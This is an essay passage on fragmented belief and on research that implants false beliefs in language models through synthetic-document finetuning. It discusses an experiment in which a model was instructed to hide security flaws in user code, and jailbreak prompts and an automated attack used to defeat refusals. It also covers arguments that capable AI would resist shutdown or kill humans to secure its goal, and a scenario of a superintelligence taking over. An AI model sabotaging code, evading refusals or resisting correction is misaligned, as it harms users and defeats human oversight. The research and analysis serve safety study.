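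Elga and Rayo's solution is to model a person as having several sets of degrees of confidence, each coherent, with the situation determining which one guides a choice. They ask whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". Many people can't think of one, even though most know how to spell "dreamt". Suppose someone offers a woman a £5 ticket that pays £10 if there is such a word. She can't think of one and puts the chance at 10 per cent, so she values the ticket at £1 and refuses it. If she had just written "dreamt" in a letter, she might have put the chance at 99 per cent, valued the ticket at £9.90 and bought it. Each choice makes sense given the information she can use at the time.

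These tables describe a pattern without explaining what causes it, and Elga and Rayo say that the rows need not match separate parts of the mind. They acknowledge that if the situations were too narrow, a table would only list things a person tends to do. The engineer's table would then include the row "The engineer reasons badly about Apollo when the subject is Apollo," which would not explain why she does so or show whether she was about to start reasoning badly about the space station.

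In *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), Andy Egan, another philosopher who works on fragmentation, says that we still need to work out how to build models of fragmented belief and how to judge whether a fragmented believer is rational. According to Elga and Rayo, he has also suggested that creatures like us may need to have fragmented beliefs. Our senses sometimes mislead us, and in some circumstances they make us believe things immediately, so it may be better if a false belief doesn't affect everything else we think before we can correct it.

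### Mistakes that survive being noticed

Smith would presumably jump back if someone shouted "petrol!", and Lewis changed his mind as soon as his fragments came together. But the engineer has seen the evidence and explained it away, so fragments can't fully account for her mistake.

In another essay, *Incoherence and Irrationality*, Davidson describes a similar experience that lasted a few minutes. He came home from work at Princeton on a warm afternoon and walked into the house next door by mistake. He found his neighbour's wife there, which didn't surprise him because she often visited. She offered him a drink, which was slightly odd. The furniture seemed to have been moved, but his wife sometimes moved it. Then he noticed that much of the furniture was new, and finally that the stairs and the fireplace had switched sides, and he realised he was in the wrong house.

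Up to that point, Davidson had been using his intelligence to defend the mistake. A less intelligent man might have run out of explanations sooner. Davidson stopped because he kept seeing evidence in the room around him, and no explanation covered all of it. The engineer has no such contact with the moon, so she can go for months without meeting a fact that she has to explain.

In the same essay, Davidson argues that people are irrational only if they go against their own standards. A man who decides on weak evidence that his neighbour stole his rake isn't irrational if he thinks the evidence is good enough. The engineer probably is irrational, since she wouldn't accept such weak arguments about a beam. Her good reasoning elsewhere makes this easier to establish. If she reasoned as badly about beams as about rockets, we might have to conclude that she had different standards, or none.

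### What reasoning tests measure

Psychologists have tried to find out how often people with good general ability reason badly. One of them, Keith Stanovich, has long argued that intelligence tests leave out much of what we mean by rational thinking, which he and his colleagues test separately. In *Rational thinking and cognitive sophistication*, Toplak, West and Stanovich studied how performance on five kinds of task changes with age and relates to cognitive ability and thinking styles. The examples below illustrate each kind of task.

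- **Denominator neglect.** A prize draw offers a choice between a bowl with 1 winning ticket in 10 and a bowl with 8 in 100. Some people prefer the second because it has more winning tickets, though it gives them an 8 per cent chance instead of 10.
- **Belief bias.** "All living things need water. Roses need water. So roses are living things." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow.
- **Base rates.** One person in 1,000 has a disease. A test detects every case, but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive and only one is ill, so a positive result means roughly a 2 per cent chance of illness.
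- **Framing.** A treatment that saves 200 people out of 600 sounds better than one that lets 400 of them die.
- **Otherside thinking.** Someone who favours a policy tries to think of good arguments against it.

A person could get a high mark on a vocabulary test or a number puzzle without doing well on any of these. How often this happens depends on how closely the two kinds of score are related. In *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter quotes West, Meserve and Stanovich, who write that people with more cognitive ability tend to show less of most biases.

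Even so, many able people will be more biased than most. If ability and some bias both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of −0.3, about 40 per cent of the people in the top half for ability would also be in the top half for bias, compared with 50 per cent if there were no correlation.

These tests are better evidence on whether able people reason badly than on whether their bad reasoning is confined to one domain. A doctor who ignores base rates will misjudge the likelihood of rare diseases. She may also misjudge burglar alarms and job applicants, because the same faulty inference could occur wherever probabilities matter.

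### Able people who think they are less biased than others

One such mistake is about people's own reasoning. People tend to say that others are more prone to biased thinking than they are themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot.

Earlier research had mostly looked at social biases. In two studies reported in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people also have a bias blind spot for many of the classic errors of reasoning. They compared each person's blind spot with four measures of what they called cognitive sophistication: self-reported scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test; a short test of whether people check answers that seem obvious; and two questionnaires, on how much people enjoy thinking and how open-minded they are. People who scored higher tended to have larger blind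 spots.

One possible explanation is that clever people really are less biased than others, in which case their bias blind spot isn't a mistake. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, a later paper that tests several explanations, calls this the cognitive sophistication hypothesis. But it also reports that West and colleagues found their participants' sophistication was generally unrelated to how biased they were, so most of those who thought themselves less biased had no good reason to.

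This is harder to reconcile with the claim that bias generally falls as ability rises. West and colleagues acknowledged that their bias blind spot result ran against most earlier research, and the biases in their own studies may have been ones that ability does little to prevent. In the *New Yorker* article "Why smart people are stupid", Jonah Lehrer went much further and reported that clever people are more prone to bias in general. The LessWrong commenter rightly objects that the studies did not find this.

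The finding they did report is worrying for anyone who hopes that intelligent people will correct their own blind spots. Someone who is sure that bias is a problem for other people has little reason to ask for help, unlike the negotiator who knows she can't read faces. Doing well in exams doesn't seem to make such people more likely to notice their own bias.

### Delusions about a single subject

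The most striking cases of people being irrational about one thing come from psychiatry, where some delusions concern only one theme. A man with the Capgras delusion, for example, believes that an impostor who looks exactly like his wife has taken her place. He may admit that the idea sounds incredible, and he may still be able to discuss the news or work out a restaurant bill much as before.

According to one influential account, the delusion requires two faults. Most of us have a small emotional response when we see a familiar face. The man has lost this response, a loss often caused by brain damage, so his wife looks right but feels like a stranger. This explains why the thought of an impostor occurs to him, but not why he accepts it, since other people lose the same response without developing the delusion. So the account adds a second fault, in whatever normally leads us to reject an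 idea that conflicts with everything else we know.

Some psychologists think the second fault isn't needed to explain the delusion, because the man is reasoning more or less normally about a very strange experience. If they are right, the delusion isn't really a failure of reasoning, and he is less like the engineer than he seems.

If there is a second fault, a general weakness in rejecting wild ideas, the man may be less sound about the rest than he appears. The weakness would do little harm when he had no wild ideas to reject. He might have only one delusion because he has had only one experience strange enough to suggest one, and a second such experience could produce another.

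People who insist that their wife or husband has been replaced by an impostor don't always act on the belief. Some never go to the police or look for the missing person. Lewis might have said that the belief belongs to a fragment of their belief system that guides what they say about the impostor and not much else. That would fit their behaviour, but it would not explain why the fragment formed.

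### What a successful career can tell us

People who reason badly about one subject can still do excellent work. Kary Mullis shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for inventing the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that laboratories worldwide still use. He also publicly denied that HIV causes AIDS, a mistake about biology, close to his own field.

Mullis's career is good evidence that great ability and bad reasoning can exist in the same person. It doesn't show that the bad reasoning did him no harm, because we don't know what he would have achieved without it. His most famous invention could hardly have suffered, since he made it in 1983, before most people had heard of HIV.

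We also hear about Mullis because he succeeded. A chemist with the same talent but a false belief about something her experiments depended on might have published little, and nobody would now cite her as an example of what a person can achieve despite a blind spot.

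## Does a flaw put into an AI system stay in its own domain?

Researchers can make two copies of an AI system, give one a false belief, and ask both the same questions. We can't make that comparison with Kary Mullis, so we can't find out what he would have achieved without his false belief about HIV.

Several groups have put false beliefs into AI systems, and many of those beliefs took hold. But there is an argument that a much more capable system could not keep certain false beliefs.

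### One wrong sum

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a system that has learned the general method of arithmetic by working through many problems. Its builders now want it to believe, as a single exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. He allows that they might train it to give this answer on problems like those used in training, but he thinks the exception is "incredibly likely to break" when a system that can handle unfamiliar maths is given new kinds of problems.

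Yudkowsky uses the sum as an analogy for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown because, as he puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He therefore thinks training a capable agent to accept shutdown means adding an exception that the rest of its reasoning works against.

The analogy is imperfect because an agent that thinks 222 + 222 = 555 is wrong, whereas an agent that wanted people to be able to switch it off might have an odd preference but need not be wrong about anything. Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the essay that beliefs and goals respond differently to training. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes, and nothing comparable happens to an agent with an unusual goal. The arithmetic example may therefore be a better guide to blind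 spots than to corrigibility.

He uses "hits back" to describe a fairly mechanical process. Developers train a system by having it make predictions, measuring the errors, and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce them. This tends to remove false beliefs that cause bad predictions, but only if those beliefs affect a prediction the developers check, and only while training continues.

### Could a system wall off the exception?

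The exception doesn't have to be contradictory. We can define an operation, ⊕, that gives the same answers as addition except that 222 ⊕ 222 = 555. But ⊕ isn't addition, because the way we group the numbers now affects the answer:

- (222 ⊕ 222) ⊕ 1 = 555 ⊕ 1 = 556
- 222 ⊕ (222 ⊕ 1) = 222 ⊕ 223 = 445

A system could use ⊕ forever without contradicting itself, provided it didn't apply the usual rules of addition to ⊕. If it did, it would soon reach a contradiction. Suppose it adds four 111s. Adding them one at a time gives 222, 333 and then 444. Adding them in pairs gives 222 + 222, which it calculates as 555. So 444 = 555. Subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111, and dividing by 111 gives 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any other number then makes that number equal to zero too.

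People often avoid the consequences of a contradiction by never thinking of both halves at once. That is harder in arithmetic, where the same few rules come up in every calculation.

Suppose an AI system built to believe that 222 + 222 = 555 runs a warehouse and takes delivery of two pallets, each with 222 boxes. It expects 555 boxes, its scanner counts 444, and it reports 111 stolen. It reports the same loss every time two such pallets arrive. If the system habitually traces surprises back to their causes, it will eventually suspect its arithmetic. To prevent this, its builders would have to stop it from questioning the false sum, and also from questioning that restriction, which would itself look like a fault to correct.

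Even if they managed this, the system could get the right total by another route. It could add 221 and 223. It could also multiply both numbers by four, add 888 and 888 to get 1,776, and divide by four to get 444. If the builders banned addition altogether, a capable system could invent the same operation under a different name. It might answer "555" whenever anyone asked for 222 + 222 while using 444 in all its plans. It would then pass the builders' test without having a blind spot about the sum.

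The builders could get the same result with far less work by adding a line of code that returns 555 for the exact question "What is 222 + 222?" and sends every other question to the AI. They would still have to decide whether the line should also cover the sum written in words, or a question about how many apples Alice and Bob have in total if they have 222 each. Whatever they decided, the AI's own arithmetic would stay the same.

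So if the false sum connects with the rest of what the system knows, it causes other errors until something corrects it, and if it doesn't connect, it is hardly a belief. This seems right about arithmetic, but few subjects are as tightly connected. A system could be wrong about the result of an election or the best temperature for baking a cake without having to revise much else.

In a 2026 online debate about the orthogonality thesis, one participant proposed the goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. (It isn't, because it equals 2 times 2.) The participant didn't know whether anyone could make a mind with this goal.

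An agent with this goal would want to keep its false belief that 4 is prime, but it would have to avoid a lot of evidence. One quick test for primes, related to tests that encryption software uses, is to raise a smaller positive whole number to the power of one less than the suspected prime, then divide the result by the suspected prime. If the suspected prime really is prime, the remainder is always 1. For 5, 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 1. For 4, 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 3. To avoid results like this reliably, some part of the agent would need to know which calculations produce them, and that part would presumably know that 4 isn't prime.

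The belief need not stop the agent from making paperclips. The agent could still pack four clips in two rows of two, unless it used the belief to conclude that this was impossible. Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and a goal that requires the agent to be wrong about something seems to belong in the same group.

### Teaching a model something false

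The experiments mostly use large language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it. Researchers can then fine-tune a model, which means training it further on text of their choice. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, used this method to give models false beliefs:

1. They described in detail a world in which the false claim was true.
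2. They had a language model turn the description into thousands of invented documents of the kinds that might mention the claim online.
3. They fine-tuned the model they were studying on these documents, as if they were ordinary training text.

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many different contexts. They leave open whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a forum post that repeats some of their work, suggests that models have a collection of tendencies that resemble beliefs rather than crisp beliefs that can be checked.

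Wang and colleagues mainly tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, and used 40,000 documents. They tried 12 false claims. Four were about events after the model's training data ended, such as a plane landing safely when it had crashed. Four were about earlier events. They called the other four egregious, and these included claims that gravity follows an inverse cube law and that cooks should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

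Another of the egregious claims was that the result of a mathematical expression depends on where you are. This is fairly close to Yudkowsky's example, but it would make every sum depend on location rather than create a single exception.

On most of the tests, the models came to believe most of the claims. In the strictest test, the researchers showed a model the true account and the false one and asked which was more likely. The models chose the false account less often when the claim was less plausible to begin with, and least often for the egregious claims.

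Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found much the same with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model made by Meta. On most measures, the probability the model assigned to each false answer before fine-tuning accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how well the claims took hold. Subtle falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, took hold readily.

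These results fit Yudkowsky's argument reasonably well, because the claims that conflicted with most of what a model already knew were the hardest to implant. But even the egregious claims had an advantage over his example of 222 + 222, because Slocum and colleagues gave the model a whole story in which each claim made sense. A story in which gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, could cover whether the year was still the same length. Nobody could write a comparable story about a wrong answer to 222 + 222 without changing the rest of arithmetic.

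### False beliefs can spread through good reasoning

Slocum and colleagues tested how far a false belief spread by asking questions that didn't mention it. They asked the model with the false belief about cakes to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance.

Suppose a bakery has 20 ovens that cost £10,000 each. If the ovens last ten years at normal temperatures, replacing them will cost an average of £20,000 a year. If they last only eight years at the higher temperature, it will cost £25,000. A model that believes in the higher temperature and reasons well will therefore overestimate the annual cost by £5,000.

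The fine-tuned model often made inferences of this kind. Its belief about gravity even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. All the invented documents were in English, but the false beliefs also showed up when the researchers asked their questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

The reasoning in the bakery example is sound, since the wrong cost follows logically from the wrong temperature. So a false belief can spread *because* a system reasons well, and we might expect a better reasoner to carry it further. By Bostrom's definition, the model may have lost hardly any of its general skill at planning. But the critics would say that a belief about cakes now overlaps with goals such as budgeting for a bakery or insuring one.

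How far a false belief spreads in a model also depends on how researchers instill it. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how diverse they were. Models trained on the least diverse set, in which every document paraphrased the same description, gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as the other models did. But they were much less likely to reason from the belief to its consequences. Direct questions about a false belief therefore don't show whether it has affected the model's reasoning in other domains.

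They also compared three ways of inserting a belief:

| Method | Does the model apply the belief elsewhere? | Does the belief survive a challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model in its instructions | Mostly | Mostly not |
| Editing particular associations inside the model | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Fine-tuning on varied documents | Mostly | Mostly, except for some egregious claims |

The editing method comes closest to what Yudkowsky's builders want. It tries to change one association directly, so that a model links France's capital with Rome instead of Paris. The edited models often picked up one aspect of a false claim without forming a coherent belief. The flaw stayed fairly local, but mainly because the edit changed so little.

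Telling a model a claim in its instructions had the opposite problem. The model used the claim in many kinds of reasoning but often dropped it when someone argued against it.

### Beliefs that a model both uses and rejects

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravity between them to a quarter. Under an inverse cube law, it would fall to an eighth. The model that Wang and colleagues had trained on the false law used it to solve a physics problem, but when they showed the model both laws and asked which was right, it chose Newton's. Slocum and colleagues saw something similar when they asked their model to find the mistakes in a passage about the false law.

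This looks a lot like fragmentation in people, whose beliefs can depend on the situation they are in. A physics exercise brings up one law and a request to check a text brings up the other. Whether the model believes a law is therefore a poor question unless it specifies the task.

In an odder case, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to believe that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed it to hide security flaws in code it wrote for users. The model sometimes added these comments, which in principle would have helped people find the sabotage. Yet when the researchers showed it both this claim and the contrary account, it almost always recognised that the claim was false.

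So a model can act on a claim that it would reject if it considered it, and do worse at its assigned goal as a result. The researchers add that simply stating the claim in the instructions had the same effect, so the model may have been going along with what it had read.

Slocum and colleagues found that making a model think for longer hardly changed its false beliefs. They used Qwen3-32B, which is designed to reason at length before answering. They told it to think critically and look for contradictions, and gave it up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) to do so. It switched sides partway through its reasoning at most 10 per cent of the time. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims but towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

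Arguing with the fine-tuned models didn't work much better. A second model pointed out contradictions in the false claims over four turns, but the fine-tuned models kept most of the claims and often produced arguments to persuade the second model. Like Davidson in his neighbour's living room, they used their ability in defence of the mistake. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles reduced its false beliefs only slightly.

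The models also showed little resistance during training. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the egregious beliefs but had little or no effect on the others. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice, so they were able to reject the documents, but training on the text still changed them.

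Training the models to pretend did prevent the beliefs from forming. The researchers fine-tuned them on conversations that began with an instruction to treat a false account as true. When the instruction was later removed, the models answered truthfully. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the training affected how the models play a role but not how they ordinarily answer.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the methods, so that a false belief would appear only when the model's instructions contained it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a few hundred documents for each claim, always with the claim in the instructions. This worked better than instructions alone, but the model abandoned the beliefs after several turns of argument. Comparison models trained in the usual way were better at keeping the beliefs, but they had seen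 10,000 documents for each claim, which may explain part of the difference.

### Changes in unrelated places

A false belief about ovens should change a model's beliefs about bakeries but not about dentists. Some experiments did find changes in beliefs about unrelated subjects, though the falsehood itself may not have caused them.

Slocum and colleagues taught a model that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval. The simplest version of their method made the model bring up the drug far too often. It might mention Relyvrio to someone who asked for advice about a career in healthcare policy or for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson.

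They describe this as the subject becoming more prominent, which need not involve any new false belief. They largely fixed it by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and putting a tag at the start of each invented document. The model then learned to raise the subject when it saw the tag and mostly left it alone otherwise. Since changing the training method reduced the problem, it was probably a side effect of training on so much text about one subject.

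*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, another forum post, examines how such training changes a model's related and unrelated beliefs. For example, a model that learns that astronomers have found a new planet should become more confident that publishers will update astronomy textbooks. A model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) changed its related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its unrelated beliefs less but didn't always update the related ones much.

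This is almost the opposite of what we might hope for from a larger model, which should be better at working out what follows from a new fact. Two models are too few to tell whether size was the cause.

Training a model on opinions about one subject can also affect how it does on others. According to *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations changed their answers less as the questions moved further from politics, but the training still affected their performance on a task about gender bias. Political opinions aren't necessarily mistakes, so this is evidence about the effects of narrow training more than about blind spots.

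### Ignorance, false belief and faulty inference

The best evidence that a flaw can stay local comes from an attempt to make models less dangerous. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on false information about four topics, including how to make the poison ricin and how to make a Molotov cocktail. When they used long prompts designed to break down the models' refusals, the models almost always gave the false information, such as a Molotov cocktail recipe that called for orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint leaves.

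The models' general abilities stayed about the same. False beliefs about ricin and methamphetamine didn't lower their scores on a college chemistry test either.

The models showed some signs of damage elsewhere. Their score on a safety test fell from 0.96 to 0.90. The researchers also tried an automated attack that searches for text to defeat a model's refusals. It failed against the original model but worked on the fine-tuned ones, although the recipes they gave were still false. Wang and colleagues describe the models' safety as roughly unchanged, but fine-tuning may have made the models' refusals a little easier to overcome.

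These models gave confident instructions for Molotov cocktails that involved mint, whereas a model ignorant of the subject might have said that it didn't know or looked up the answer. To make a model ignorant, developers would have to remove the knowledge or keep the model from learning it. Wang and colleagues note that earlier removal methods often left the knowledge in the model, and a little more fine-tuning could bring it back. Slocum and colleagues cite a different approach, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which filtered the training data.

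An agent that knows what it's missing can get help, as the negotiator who can't read faces does. If developers want the gap to last, this is a problem, because a capable agent with internet access could look up what they left out. If they instead give the agent a false belief, it has less reason to look. But a false belief has implications, and the agent could notice that one of them is wrong.

Faulty ways of inferring are a different problem, and we can learn less about them from these experiments. The researchers taught the models false statements, and the models mostly reasoned from them normally. A faulty way of inferring, such as ignoring base rates, is not tied to a particular subject.

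There is one hint of a general weakness. When Qwen3-32B failed to talk itself out of its false beliefs, Slocum and colleagues suggested that current training methods don't reward models for questioning what they firmly believe. If so, the same failure to question beliefs could preserve a false belief about cakes, another about gravity and many others. Each would look like a separate blind spot, but they would all last for the same reason. The second fault in the two-fault account of delusions would work in much the same way.

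### Would a more capable system keep its false beliefs?

So far, false beliefs have been no harder to implant in larger models. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and belief in the claims was at least as strong in the larger models as in the smaller ones. The method worked especially well on GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested. Wang and colleagues compared three Claude models of increasing ability and found roughly the same level of belief in the egregious claims in all three.

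This counts against the simple idea that intelligence gets rid of false beliefs. Intelligence may even have helped establish them in these experiments, since larger models tend to learn more from the same amount of text. But the comparisons between models of different sizes mainly tested the models on the false claims themselves. They didn't measure whether larger models also drew more conclusions from those claims, where contradictions would be most likely to appear.

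The models also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A person who thought that cakes should bake at 450°F would probably burn a few and turn the oven down, but a language model can keep recommending 450°F without ever seeing the result. Yudkowsky's argument depends on wrong predictions having consequences that change the system, and no further training corrected these models after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues accept that a model might gradually lose its false beliefs if it worked as an agent and regularly dealt with outside information.

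Some evidence also suggests that models retain traces that could reveal an implanted belief. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical test that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is processing a true or false statement. However, ordinary probes, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a more demanding test. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single small model, and trained probes to find a difference between truth and falsehood that would carry over to claims not used in training. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before that.

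The researchers warn that a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model secretly disbelieves a claim. The invented documents used unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked up on something like that. They also acknowledge that an intelligent enough model that knew about the method might use such clues to work out which of its beliefs were false. The models they tested did not do this, and teaching them about the method did not change how firmly they held their false beliefs.

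These experiments therefore give us little reason to think that a superintelligence could be made to believe 222 + 222 = 555. The false beliefs that were easiest to instil were plausible and conflicted with little else, and models abandoned some of the less plausible ones when examining them directly. A system that acted in the world, checked its results and kept learning would test its beliefs far more than any of these experiments did.

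But it wouldn't put the same pressure on all of them. A superintelligence that never built anything out of Roman concrete might never discover that it was wrong about methane, and for most goals that mistake would do no harm. The worrying exceptions are beliefs like the dogmatic agent's fear of the right lever, which stop an agent from collecting the evidence its training would need to correct them.

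## Could a superintelligence be blind to moral facts?

A machine that thinks 222 + 222 = 555 will eventually miscount boxes. It is harder to say what would go wrong for a machine that saw nothing wrong with killing people. It could count boxes, design factories and forecast the weather as well as any other machine. If there are facts about right and wrong, it would be missing them, but it might never make a bad prediction that showed this.

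Bostrom was discussing a machine like this when he added his bracketed remark. He supposes that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that anyone who fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated to act on them. Even then, he says, an agent might plan flawlessly while lacking the faculty needed to comprehend moral facts. If such an agent is possible, he says, the orthogonality thesis could still be true, but he doesn't show that one is possible.

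He is answering what a philosophy blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), calls the motivating belief objection. According to this objection, some true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, and more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, so a superintelligence must have certain goals and can't have others. If "cruelty is wrong" is a belief of this kind, no superintelligence could be indifferent to cruelty.

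David Hume would have rejected the first step, because he thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. The belief that a stove is hot keeps your hand away only because you don't want to burn yourself. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but doesn't want to depend on it, so he offers three other ways out:

- The agent might have some other desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs motivate it to do.
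- Even enormous intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it.
- The agent might work so differently from us that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

An agent whose desire to make paperclips overrides its other desires is not blind to moral facts. It recognizes that it should stop and feels some pull to do so, but carries on, like a smoker who lights a cigarette while believing that she should quit. An agent that never acquires the relevant moral beliefs may well be blind to those facts, and a missing faculty would explain why.

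### Does predicting people require moral knowledge?

The online essay that presses the overlap argument against Bostrom also applies it to morality. A machine counting sand on an empty planet might do perfectly well without moral knowledge, but a machine with plans for people might not. The essay's author, who cheerfully warns readers to expect motivated reasoning, relies on three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths, and they motivate whoever grasps them.
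2. Human behaviour depends so much on these truths that nobody could predict it accurately without grasping them.
3. An agent can't be excellent at achieving goals that affect people unless it can accurately predict what people will do.

People would try to stop a machine that planned to turn everyone into paperclips, so the machine would have to predict what they would do. It would learn about morality in the process, and what it learned would motivate it to change its plans so that they didn't harm anyone.

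The essay lists some exceptions to the third premise. A machine's project might be too small or subtle for anyone to notice, or so remote that people would notice too late. The machine might also be so powerful that nothing people did would matter. The author doesn't think these exceptions would help a hostile machine much at present, because hiding a large project from people requires understanding them, and no machine is yet powerful enough to ignore them. But the author admits that if we first handed control of everything to less intelligent systems, a later superintelligence might be able to take over without predicting us at all.

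A machine could also build a separate program to forecast what people will do, and use the forecasts without knowing how the program makes them, much as the negotiator brings along a colleague who reads faces. If moral understanding motivated anything, it would motivate the forecasting program, which doesn't control the paperclips.

A bigger problem with the second premise is that what people do depends on what they *believe* is right, and those beliefs may be mistaken. Suppose 100 moral questions have true answers, and the people in a town get 80 of them right. A forecaster who knew only the true answers would predict the townspeople's opinions correctly 80 times. One who knew only their opinions would be right all 100 times, so learning the true answers wouldn't improve her forecasts.

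The essay stresses novel situations, where no opinions are on record. If the townspeople usually work out the right answer in the end, the truth would be a good guide to what they will decide. But so would knowing how they reason, which comparisons they find persuasive, and whom they listen to. A forecaster who knew all that could also predict their mistakes.

Even if there are moral truths, human behaviour might not depend on them. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that evolution gave us our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, which the beliefs could have done whether or not they were true. If these arguments are right, a machine could predict our behaviour from our history and psychology without referring to moral truths. Dale and Saad are more concerned that an AI system might accept such an argument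 and drastically revise the values we had given it.

In the three-premise argument, the claim that moral facts affect human behaviour is treated as hardly needing defence, because human behaviour gave rise to the idea of such facts. But human behaviour also gave rise to the idea of witches, and that doesn't show that witches exist or affect what people do.

### From knowing what people value to caring about it

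Suppose predicting people does take some moral knowledge. The argument still works only if this is the kind of knowledge that motivates.

Moral internalists believe that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Their opponents often cite amoralists, who might write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice but have no motivation to follow it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that internalists don't usually deny that people could be like this, only that such people are making real moral judgements. On one such view, an amoralist who says that stealing is "wrong" is using the word as if in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call wrong.

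A superintelligence could likewise tell us that killing is wrong, predict exactly who would try to prevent a killing, and then turn us all into paperclips. Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism doesn't rule this out, and implies only that the machine never sincerely judged that killing was wrong.

So the three-premise argument seems to use "grasp" in two senses.

| What it means to grasp that an act is wrong | Does it motivate? | Does predicting people require it? |
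|---|---|---|
| Knowing that people call the act wrong, and how they react to it | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Sincerely judging that the act is wrong | Yes, if internalism is true | Probably not |

Rescuing the argument would require showing that nobody can fully master the first kind of knowledge without the second. Perhaps we can't apply a word like "cruel" to new cases as other people do unless we share some of the concern behind it. That may be true of some people, but con artists seem able to predict pity very well without feeling any. The essay itself allows that moral knowledge that is only implicit in a machine's predictions might not motivate the machine.

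### Müller and Cannon on the limits of a machine's thoughts

Müller and Cannon attack the idea of a morally blind superintelligence from another direction. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could wipe us out as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

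They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means general intelligence in premise 1 and only instrumental intelligence in premise 2. The argument would then fail in the same way as "My money is in a bank, and a bank is the side of a river, so my money is at the side of a river."

If we use the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout, it isn't obvious how a chess program would escape our control, because a program that only looks for good chess moves doesn't represent anything outside the board. Müller and Cannon discuss a scenario of Omohundro's in which a chess computer realises that it could play better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and a guarantee of its own survival. It might even conclude that killing all humans was the safest way to win. To reach any of these conclusions, it would have to consider more than chess moves, including its own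 situation in the world.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child might decide that the point of the game isn't to win. If a machine can widen its view enough to be dangerous, they ask, what would stop it from going a little further and considering whether its goal is any good?

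They illustrate this with a much improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. They list four thoughts that the standard argument allows it to have and ten that the argument seems to rule out. Some are paraphrased below.

| Thoughts the machine can supposedly have | Thoughts it supposedly can't have |
|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |
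| I could win by bribing my opponent, so I'll rob a bank. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| I should kill all humans, because it would improve my chances of winning. | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. |
| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances. | World domination may involve suffering and violate people's rights. |

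"The line seems to be arbitrary," they write. If they are right, it is strange to expect a superintelligence to have a moral blind spot, since such a system could consider everything relevant to its situation except whether it should be doing what it is doing.

Some of the forbidden thoughts seem useful to a Go player. One is that world domination would involve suffering, and a machine that didn't know this would be surprised by the resistance. Another of the ten is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, which a machine could accept if it wanted to avoid becoming a money pump.

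### Considering a claim and concluding it

Häggström replies that "can have the thought" is ambiguous. It might mean that the machine can consider whether a claim is true, or that it can also conclude that the claim is true. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, so it can consider whether killing all humans would be bad. But it won't conclude that a false claim is true, such as Häggström's example that the moon is made of green cheese. If it can't conclude that killing everyone would be bad, this might likewise result from its intelligence, not a gap in it.

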